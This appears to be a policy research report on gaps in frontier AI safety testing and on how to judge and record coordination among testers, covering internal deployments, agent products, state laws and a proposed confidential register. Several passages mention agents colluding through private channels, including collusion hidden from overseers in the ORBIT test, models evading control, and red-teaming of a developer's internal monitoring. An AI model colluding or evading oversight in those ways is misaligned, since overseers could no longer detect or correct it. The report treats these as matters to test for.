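Developers' internal use of their own models is the best-supported example of a neglected setting. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. These models often work with high autonomy and access to sensitive systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Yet the Future of Life Institute limited its tables of tests to externally released models because it had too little information about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal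 Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) states that there is no standard procedure for reporting on internally used models.

Outsiders see little of this setting, but some testing happens. METR's report on rogue deployments covered four companies. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

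Finished agent products are also neglected. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only four had a system card for the agent itself. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The developers of those models test them, but the tests may not cover the tools, memory and permissions that a product adds.

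There is much less evidence on languages, because neither map records which language a test used. The international network's exercises show that institutes can run tests in ten languages, but not how often anyone does. Staufer and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers check their coverage of safety frameworks, but they warn that they may still have missed documents in other languages.

The strongest evidence of unreported tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 advanced systems but named few of them. Some cells that look empty on public maps should therefore almost certainly be filled, but outsiders can't tell which. Asking developers may not help much either. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and the developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments.

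### When an empty cell is a gap

An empty cell is a gap if it meets three conditions:

- The risk is plausible for that model, given what the model can do and how people use it.
- No substitute evidence exists, such as a test of a very similar model.
- Somebody could build a usable test with current methods and obtainable access.

If the first condition fails, the test isn't needed. If the second fails, someone has already answered the question well enough. If only the third fails, the money should go to research on methods. A test may have gone unreported, so an outsider can usually conclude only that a cell is probably a gap.

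The second condition is the hardest to judge, because a test that sounds relevant may be a poor substitute for one that measures the risk itself. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks, covering harmful requests, hidden malicious instructions, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. They used Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, to measure how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. W was 0.10, with no evidence of agreement beyond chance. Four benchmarks is a small sample, but a good score for resisting hidden instructions shouldn't fill a cell for misalignment.

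### Manipulation at OpenAI and Meta

The Safety Index shows no manipulation test for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The risk is plausible, since Google DeepMind found that talking to Gemini 3.1 Pro changed people's beliefs more than a non-AI method did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also outperformed its predecessor in both of the company's simulated influence campaigns, so the ability seems to be growing.

Some evidence can partly substitute for tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted, but those reports can only cover campaigns it detected. Results for Claude and Gemini suggest what a similar model might do, but they don't show how GPT-5.5 behaves.

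Usable tests already exist. Google DeepMind used simulated conversations to measure how often its model tried manipulative techniques, and a study with human participants to measure their effect. Anthropic ran its scenarios with three levels of simulated obstacles from the social media platform, using versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests. OpenAI could have run similar tests, so this cell was probably a gap in June 2026.

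Meta's gap is narrower than its empty cell suggests, because its social engineering tests are reasonable substitute evidence of whether Muse Spark can trick someone into handing over a password. They are weaker evidence of whether it can change voters' opinions.

### Developers that publish no risk evaluations

The Safety Index has 20 unknown cells for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. Some are no longer gaps, because government institutes have tested DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models for cyberattack risks.

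Biological misuse of DeepSeek's models is one of the strongest candidates for testing on the map. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 lags the leading American models by about eight months, which would put it roughly level with those of August 2025. The International AI Safety Report records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out biological misuse. DeepSeek V4 might be weaker in biology than in other subjects, but the risk is plausible enough to check.

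The virology benchmark in the Safety Index is a poor substitute because it measures only refusals. Outsiders could run a usable test, since question sets such as SecureBio's already exist and anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. The main doubt is whether a government has already run such a test in secret, which is more likely for biology than for most domains.

For Mistral, the first condition is less certain. The Future of Life Institute chose companies partly to represent North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral's inclusion doesn't show that its models are among the most capable. A short test of general ability would help determine whether Mistral Large 3 needs a full test for AI research or scheming. The EU's AI Office may also have unpublished information about Mistral. Until someone checks, most of Mistral's cells should stay "unknown".

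### Agents working together

Neither map has a column for multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI agents interact. Two agents might collude to get around a rule, or one agent's mistake might spread to the others. These risks are plausible for any model that companies use in groups of agents. Six of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index already support a protocol for communication between agents, and all six are business platforms.

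Li and colleagues argue that single-agent tests can't predict collusion or cascading failures, since these emerge only when agents interact. An agent that refuses a harmful task might still carry out one harmless-looking part of it for another agent.

*ORBIT* (2026) shows that a usable test for collusion between AI agents can be built. Its simulations include tasks such as scheduling patients for hospital departments and dividing up work in a software team. The researchers tell some of the agents to maximize their own group's reward at the expense of the whole system, and give them a private channel. They call the collusion "direct" if the agents use the channel and gain a measurable advantage, "attempted" if they use the channel but gain no such advantage, and "hidden" if they gain an advantage without detectable coordination.

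The researchers instruct the agents to collude, so these simulations can't show how often agents would do so on their own, but they can show how much damage collusion would cause and whether an overseer would notice. Multi-agent risk therefore meets the first and third conditions. It is less certain that it meets the second for a particular model, because system cards may describe multi-agent tests that neither map includes.

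### Why the cells are empty

Some of the cells are empty because testing methods are missing. Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy and labour partly to a lack of reliable ways to evaluate them. Tests of interacting agents need a simulated organization as well as a set of questions. But a lack of methods can't explain why a company publishes no hacking or biology results, because its competitors use public benchmarks for both.

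Weak incentives are a better explanation there. Reuel and colleagues found that developers report least where bad results could harm their reputation or attract regulators. A developer that publishes nothing avoids that risk, and may lose few customers if buyers don't ask for results. The direct evidence comes from only ten interviews, but it fits the fall in environmental reporting at companies that had already shown they could produce the figures.

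Secrecy matters most for models that companies use internally. Charnock and colleagues explain that details of these models could reveal a new training run long before release, or help attackers evade safeguards. They propose that companies publish short summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what information to include. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that an unclear boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let some internal systems escape regulation entirely.

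Some Chinese developers may also test more than they publish. The Future of Life Institute describes a draft Shanghai standard that lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible high-risk abilities. The draft's detailed testing requirements focus on cyberattack, and it is only a recommended standard. It shows that Chinese standard-setters know about these risks, but not that DeepSeek or Alibaba has tested for them.

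A developer may also have good reason to think a risk is low. Testing a small, weak model for its ability to automate AI research would waste money. The EU's code allows for this by exempting a model from outside evaluation if it is already proven comparably safe. But outsiders can't assess a decision not to test, or distinguish it from neglect, unless the developer publishes it with reasons. The Safety Index gives no such reasons for any of its 20 unknown cells for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

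Weak incentives seem the most likely main cause of those 20 cells, although secrecy may account for some. For manipulation, low priority is a more plausible explanation than a lack of methods, since only two of twelve companies name manipulation in their safety frameworks.

### Should testers concentrate on a few severe risks?

The Future of Life Institute argues that market forces are often enough to manage routine risks, while rare and severe ones require deliberate foresight. A company whose chatbot insults customers will lose business and so has a strong reason to fix the problem, but no company would bear all the harm from a pandemic that its model helped to cause. Specialist testers are also scarce, so a biologist's time is better spent on weapons risks than on testing every risk on a long list.

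That is a good argument for how to allocate expensive tests, but market forces work only when a harm also hurts the company. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees thought bias and unequal performance threatened companies' reputations less than toxic output did. People who label data or live near a power station that supplies a data centre are often not the company's customers, so they have little influence over what it tests.

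Severity is also hard to judge without evidence. The wrongful-death lawsuits concern a harm that neither map tracks, so a tester who looked only at the twelve columns would have no reason to investigate it.

The two maps leave out about ten subdomains that tests or disclosures could cover. Adding them for the nine developers in the Safety Index would create about 90 new cells. Fully testing every cell would be a poor use of money, but searching the developers' documents would be cheap, and a light test could follow where the risk looked plausible. Most of the specialist budget could still go to weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

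## What data would show whether coordination works

A coverage map can fill up even if the testers ignore each other's work. For example, Meta and xAI could have filled their five new cells between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index without looking at anyone else's tests.

New laws, such as the disclosure law California enacted between the two editions, can push developers to run more tests or to publish tests they were already running. Bigger budgets also pay for more tests, so Anthropic and Accenture's investment in evaluation capacity should fill some cells whether or not they coordinate with other testers. Better reporting can fill a cell without any new test.

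Coordination could also succeed without increasing the number of risks that get tested. If three organizations agree that only one of them will test a model for hacking ability, that risk is still covered, with less duplicated work. But duplication would also fall if the other two had lost their funding, so a drop in duplication alone wouldn't show that coordination worked.

### What a judgement needs

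To judge whether coordination worked, a researcher needs a baseline, a dated coordination event, a comparison group and a measure of effort.

The baseline is a map of who tested which risks before coordination began, made with the same counting rules as the later map. In the Safety Index, changing the counting rules alone could look like nine points of progress.

The coordination event is the date when testers could first take each other's plans into account, such as the day a shared list of planned tests opens. The government institutes' joint exercises are a weak candidate because the institutes split the work within single tests rather than dividing a list of models or risks among themselves.

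The comparison group is a set of models or a risk domain where testers didn't coordinate but laws, news and budgets were similar. Researchers could measure effort by the days staff spent on tests and the computing power they used. Without a measure of effort, researchers can't tell whether testers directed their work better or just did more of it.

The researcher should also choose the outcomes in advance. Coverage should include only cells where a test is needed, and the count of duplicate tests should exclude replications.

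### A before-and-after comparison

Suppose outside testers of cyberattack risk start sharing their plans on 1 July, but outside testers of biological risk don't. Developers release 20 models in the six months before that date and 20 in the six months after. Every model needs a test in both domains. All the numbers are invented.

| | Cyberattack, before | Cyberattack, after | Biological, before | Biological, after |
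|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with an outside test | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) | 11 (55%) |
| Outside tests | 24 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Duplicate tests | 9 (37.5%) | 6 (20%) | 6 (30%) | 7 (28%) |
| Days of testers' work | 480 | 600 | 400 | 500 |

Coverage of cyberattack risk rose by 30 percentage points when testers shared their plans, while coverage of biological risk rose by 15 points without coordination. The estimated effect of coordination is therefore 30 − 15 = 15 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that cyberattack coverage would also have risen by 15 points without coordination.

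Effort grew by 25% in both domains, so a larger budget for cyber testing doesn't explain the difference. For every 100 days of work, the number of models covered rose from 1.7 to 2.3 for cyberattack and from 2.0 to 2.2 for biological risk. The share of duplicate tests fell by 17.5 percentage points for cyberattack and by 2 for biological risk. Successful coordination should produce results like these, but they could still be misleading in several ways.

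Unreported tests are probably the most serious problem. Suppose that testers had secretly tested three more models for cyberattack before July, and that joining the scheme led them to publish all their later tests. True coverage before July would then have been 11 of 20 models, or 55%, and would have risen by only 15 points, the same as for biological risk. The estimated effect of coordination would therefore fall to zero.

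Coverage of the two domains may also have been changing at different rates before coordination began. If cyberattack coverage had already been rising by 15 points more than biological coverage every six months, the result would only continue that trend. A baseline covering several earlier periods would reveal this, but it wouldn't help if something new affected only one domain. For example, a cyber coordination scheme that began in August 2026 might be credited with the effects of the White House's voluntary framework for hacking tests, which dates from the same month.

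Coordination in one domain can also affect the other, because organizations such as UK AISI and CAISI work on both. If they used time saved on cyber tests to test more models for biological risk, coverage would rise in the comparison group and the estimate would be too low. If they moved biologists' computing budget to the new cyber scheme, the estimate would be too high.

Finally, the difference could be due to chance. If each model's probability of being tested is independent of the others', the standard error of the 15-point estimate is about 22 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −27 to +57 points, so the data are compatible with coordination having made coverage much worse. Each period would need about 170 models for the estimate to be twice its standard error, far more than the leading developers release in six months.

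A randomized trial would need fewer models. For each new model, a coin toss could decide whether testers see each other's plans. Laws, news and budgets would then affect both groups alike on average. If coverage were 70% with shared plans and 55% without, about 80 models in each group would give the same precision. That is still a lot of models, and the trial would allow some avoidable duplication in the group without shared plans. Testers in that group might talk to each other anyway.

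With so few models, the most useful evidence may come from individual decisions. If an institute planned a hacking test on 1 March, learned on 8 March that someone else was running the same one, and switched to a manipulation test on 10 March, the dates would be fairly direct evidence that coordination changed what it tested. Researchers can collect this evidence only if testers record their plans as well as their results.

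### What one record should contain

Each planned or completed test would need its own record. The table lists the fields and how much of each is public today.

| Field | What to record | Public today |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint and any later version it stands in for | Usually the model's name, less often the checkpoint |
| Domain | The risk domain, from a shared list | Usually, but headings differ |
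| Threat | Who might cause the harm, and how | In the more detailed system cards |
| Tester | Every organization involved, and its role | Often, though some developers don't name outside testers |
| Method | The test, its edition, and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities | In outline, rarely in full |
| Access | What the tester could see and change, and which safeguards were on | Seldom in detail |
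| Effort | Days of staff time, computing power and number of attempts | Rarely |
| Dates | When the tester planned, started and finished the test | Publication dates, but few test dates |
| Funder | Who paid for this test | Some evaluators list their funders, but seldom by test |
| Result, or reason for secrecy | The finding, or why it is withheld | Many results, few reasons |
| Tests considered and declined | What the tester decided not to do, when and why | Almost never |

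Readers would need several of these fields, including method and access, to tell duplication from replication. They could use the effort field to see whether testers had covered more models by testing each one less thoroughly.

The effort a test takes can differ a lot from what the tester planned. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits to resolve questions about earlier drafts. A record of only the planned time would understate the time they spent there by two-thirds.

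The last field matters most for judging coordination. When an evaluator skips a test because an institute is already running it, the map shows one tester in that cell, just as it would if the evaluator had never thought about the risk. A record might read, "Birch's newest model, cyberattack: declined on 4 May because the institute had scheduled the same test." An evaluator might also decline because it lacked access, staff or a suitable method, or because it judged the risk to be low. Someone looking for gaps would want to know which reason applied.

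There are few public examples of developers explaining why they did not run a particular test. Z.ai stated that it commissioned no outside testing before release, without giving a reason. Cohere explains why its framework leaves out nuclear weapons, but that explanation covers a whole domain rather than a particular test.

### Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever

The EvalEval Coalition, whose members did the study of social-impact reporting, has built the largest part of what such a record would need. Its Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for test results and a shared repository that anyone can add to. The project can also convert results from widely used testing software, including UK AISI's Inspect, to this format. The coalition's Evaluation Cards website combines these results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models.

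Every result has a label showing whether the developer, a third party or both together ran the evaluation. OpenAI's biological test using SecureBio's questions would fit the "both" label. When a developer and a third party each report a score on the same benchmark, the website keeps both scores side by side.

The website also leaves a score blank if the developer hasn't published it. In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition promises not to estimate or infer missing scores, and its *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* explains that a blank means "not reported". This is the right rule for a coverage map, but the guide also presents the website as a way to find out whether anyone evaluated a risk at all. A blank can't show that, because an organization may have run the test privately.

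In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. There could still be substantial duplication to eliminate, because a pair is much narrower than a cell. If two organizations used different sets of similar hacking challenges, their results would fall under separate pairs even though their work overlapped.

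When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences probably come from different settings rather than errors. Readers often can't check, because 96.5% of the results, grouped by model, benchmark and measure, lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the limit on answer length. Where a developer and a third party had both reported, third parties supplied 16.6% of these details, while developers supplied none.

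The website could provide a baseline for a study of coordination because the coalition keeps dated versions of the whole collection. But contributors can add old results at any time, so a later version may contain more tests from before the coordination event. A researcher should therefore sort tests by when they took place, not when they were added.

The collection would also need more fields. It covers published results, so it doesn't show who planned a test and then dropped it. Reuel and colleagues left out decisions that rarely appear in published documents, because they feared evaluators wouldn't fill in fields for them. That makes sense for a tool that has to work at scale, but those are the decisions coordination is supposed to change.

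When records are merged, the same model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". The coalition's software matches such variants so that one model isn't counted as three. For a study of duplication, it would also have to preserve the exact version, because otherwise tests of two different checkpoints could look like a repeated test of one.

### STREAM and Audit Cards

Reports that follow STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, would fill the fields for threat, model version, method and results in much more detail. They would also include the number of times the tester ran the evaluation, which gives some idea of effort, how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

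Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. For instance, none gave an example question from a benchmark or stated what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests than these combined figures suggest. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. On versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Even a reader with all three reports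 would therefore struggle to compare the tests.

Those reports are more than a year old, and developers have changed their system cards since. The version of STREAM that Reed and colleagues used covers only benchmarks, so it leaves out uplift trials and attempts by specialists to get past safeguards. STREAM also applies only to chemical and biological risk, which could make comparisons with cyberattack misleading. If developers adopted it halfway through a study, tests of biological risk might appear to become more frequent just because the reports had become more complete.

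*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for describing who carried out an evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The template also covers what changes would make the findings out of date and whether the evaluators will repeat the test. These last two details would help other testers decide when a cell in the map needs attention again.

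To see how much of this was already public, the researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. They gave each feature 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid.

Only three of the 20 reports in the sample contained anything about selection or payment, and developers wrote all three. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI contained nothing about either. METR and UK AISI describe their funding on their websites, but readers usually can't connect that information to a particular test. Researchers would need that connection to find out whether coordination had changed what each funder paid for.

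Together, these tools could supply nearly every field except the tests that testers considered but decided not to run. None of them lets testers announce a plan before they start work.

### What the law requires

Three US states have enacted laws that require large AI developers to say something about outside testing. The most extensive requirements apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

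California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer's transparency report to cover its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved (Mayer Brown, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires an identical report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

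Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act requires the same summaries in a machine-readable format. That could make a coverage map much easier to build, because software could collect the entries without anyone reading hundreds of pages. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

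These reports should fill the fields for model, domain and results, at least in summary. The tester field may be less complete, because a developer has to describe the "extent" of outside involvement, but neither the New York nor the Illinois text requires it to name the evaluators. "Two outside organizations tested the model for biological risk" might be enough to comply.

The laws also cover only some risks. The New York and Illinois definitions of catastrophic risk require a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This excludes bias, privacy and most kinds of manipulation. Read literally, it also excludes a model that helps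 a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack.

Developers need to summarize only the assessments they conduct under their own safety frameworks. They also test for risks that their frameworks don't name, and they could legally leave those tests out. None of these duties applies to testers. If an evaluator tests a released model without the developer's help, the developer doesn't have to report the test.

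Illinois will require companies to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit report must describe its methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. Those details resemble the fields for tester, method and access, but they describe the audit rather than the tests of the model, so an annual audit shouldn't count as a test for biological risk or cyberattack. The audit is useful for a coverage map because the auditor could check whether the developer described its outside testing accurately.

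The European Union's code of practice also requires signatories to obtain outside evaluations, with exceptions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, still lists this among current requirements. The code could therefore produce new tests as well as new records. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators, while California's are public.

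| Requirement | Status in December 2026 | Fields it should help fill | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Model, domain, results; extent of outside testing | Tests outside the developer's framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly in force from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Same, in machine-readable form; checks by auditors | Same as California |
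| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign | Tester and method, for regulators | Most details for the public |

None of these rules requires developers to publish how much effort went into each test, who funded it, or which tests they considered and declined. New York could go furthest without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the office that enforces it consider further reporting requirements. For example, the office could ask developers to name each outside evaluator and say when it had access.

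The state laws may not last. In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives would allow the federal government to override state AI laws for three years. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described all three states' laws as enacted.

The start dates also affect study design. If testers began sharing their plans in January 2027, a researcher would struggle to separate the effect of coordination from that of the new laws in New York and Illinois. It would be better to collect a baseline under the new laws first and start coordination later in the year. The comparison domain should also be one that the laws cover. For example, cyberattack should not be compared with manipulation, because the laws will probably increase reporting on cyberattack but not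 on manipulation.

### A confidential register

Developers have good reasons not to publish every field. A record of a planned test could reveal an unreleased model, and a detailed method could help the next developer train its model to pass the test. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. But only other testers need a full record in time to act on it, and not all of them need to see everything.

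Before starting a test, an organization could submit its plan to a confidential register, listing the model (under a code name if necessary), domain, threat, method and expected dates. The register's staff would say whether another organization had planned something similar and, if so, offer to put the two in touch. The tester would then go ahead, change the plan or drop it, and record the reason. Plans would expire if the work didn't start, so that nobody could reserve a domain and leave it untested.

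The register would help testers coordinate and give researchers the dated record of decisions they need to judge whether coordination worked. Its staff could run a randomized trial by withholding the replies for a random half of the models.

Illinois and New York offer a precedent for the confidential part. Large developers will have to send both states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials must restrict who can read the summaries, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. New York may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and they keep that protection.

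Neither state could easily run a register for everyone, though. They have no authority over UK AISI, and a non-profit evaluator might not want to give a regulator its plans. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would not be independent of the companies under test, since they are its members. An independent non-profit seems the best host. Brundage and colleagues propose one that would set government-approved standards for AI auditors and hold the auditors to account. They also recommend paying for public analysis of the number and quality of audits. The register could provide much of the data.

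Even a trustworthy host cannot guarantee confidentiality. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that courts may be able to compel disclosure of documents that a company has shared with evaluators. The register should therefore hold short records and leave the full reports with the testers.

If a register published nothing, outsiders would have to trust that it worked. Every few months, its staff could publish the number of planned, completed and declined tests in each domain, without naming models. An independent researcher with access to the records could check a sample.

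### Delayed and partial publication

Testers need to know about each other's plans immediately, but a study of whether coordination worked can wait for the data. The register could therefore publish most fields after perhaps six months. By then, the developer has often released a newer model, so the information has less commercial value. Several years would be too long, because funders would learn about gaps only in models that few people still used.

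Some results should stay secret for longer. An attacker could use a report that explains which step in producing a pathogen the model can help with. Naming only the tester and the domain, as in "UK AISI tested this model for biological risk in March", gives an attacker almost no help but still fills a cell in the map. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists a bare statement that a review took place as one option for disclosure, though it recommends detailed public reports for the assessments it proposes.

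A reader couldn't tell from this minimal entry whether a second test had agreed with the first, or whether the test was any good. STREAM offers a partial solution. If a developer omits a detail for security reasons, Reed and colleagues count it as reported when a third party attests to it. A public record could likewise read "result withheld for security reasons; method confirmed by an outside reviewer".

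Publishing gaps could help attackers. For example, a list of models that nobody has tested for biological misuse might show them where safeguards are likely to be weak. The risk seems small for well-known models, since anyone can already see which developers publish no safety results. For the few gaps where the risk is serious, the register's maintainers could alert testers and funders privately and publish the entry once someone had run a test.

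Developers might also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. The New York and Illinois laws address this by requiring a developer that redacts a required document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must also keep the full version for five years. The register could apply the same rule to results and list "trade secret" and "public safety" as separate reasons. A researcher could then see whether one company claimed secrecy far more often than others.

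Intelligence agencies may refuse to disclose even which risk domains they test. Leaving out their tests would distort a comparison between cyberattack and biological risk, the two domains where secret testing is most likely. A first trial would be easier to interpret in a domain with fewer classified tests, such as scheming.

### The cost of keeping records

Testers are already short of time, and filling in another form would take more of it. Reuel and colleagues argue in *Evaluation Cards* that new checklists for evaluators duplicate the work of writing model and system cards, and have seldom caught on.

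However, a short record needn't take long. If each took an hour, recording the 519 evaluations in the study of 75 system cards would take one person about 13 weeks. Avoiding four duplicate tests of 20 days each would save more time. The hour is a guess, and it assumes that the tester fills in the record while the details are fresh. An outsider reconstructing the dates and access from a system card a year later would need much longer and often fail.

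Software could reduce the work further by extracting the model, benchmark and score from published reports, as Evaluation Cards does, and by reading the machine-readable summaries that Illinois will require. Contracts between developers and evaluators could include a standard page listing the dates, access and payment, which both sides already have to agree on. Software can't recover an organization's decision not to run a test if nobody wrote it down, so testers would have to record these decisions when they make them, with the date and a one-line reason.
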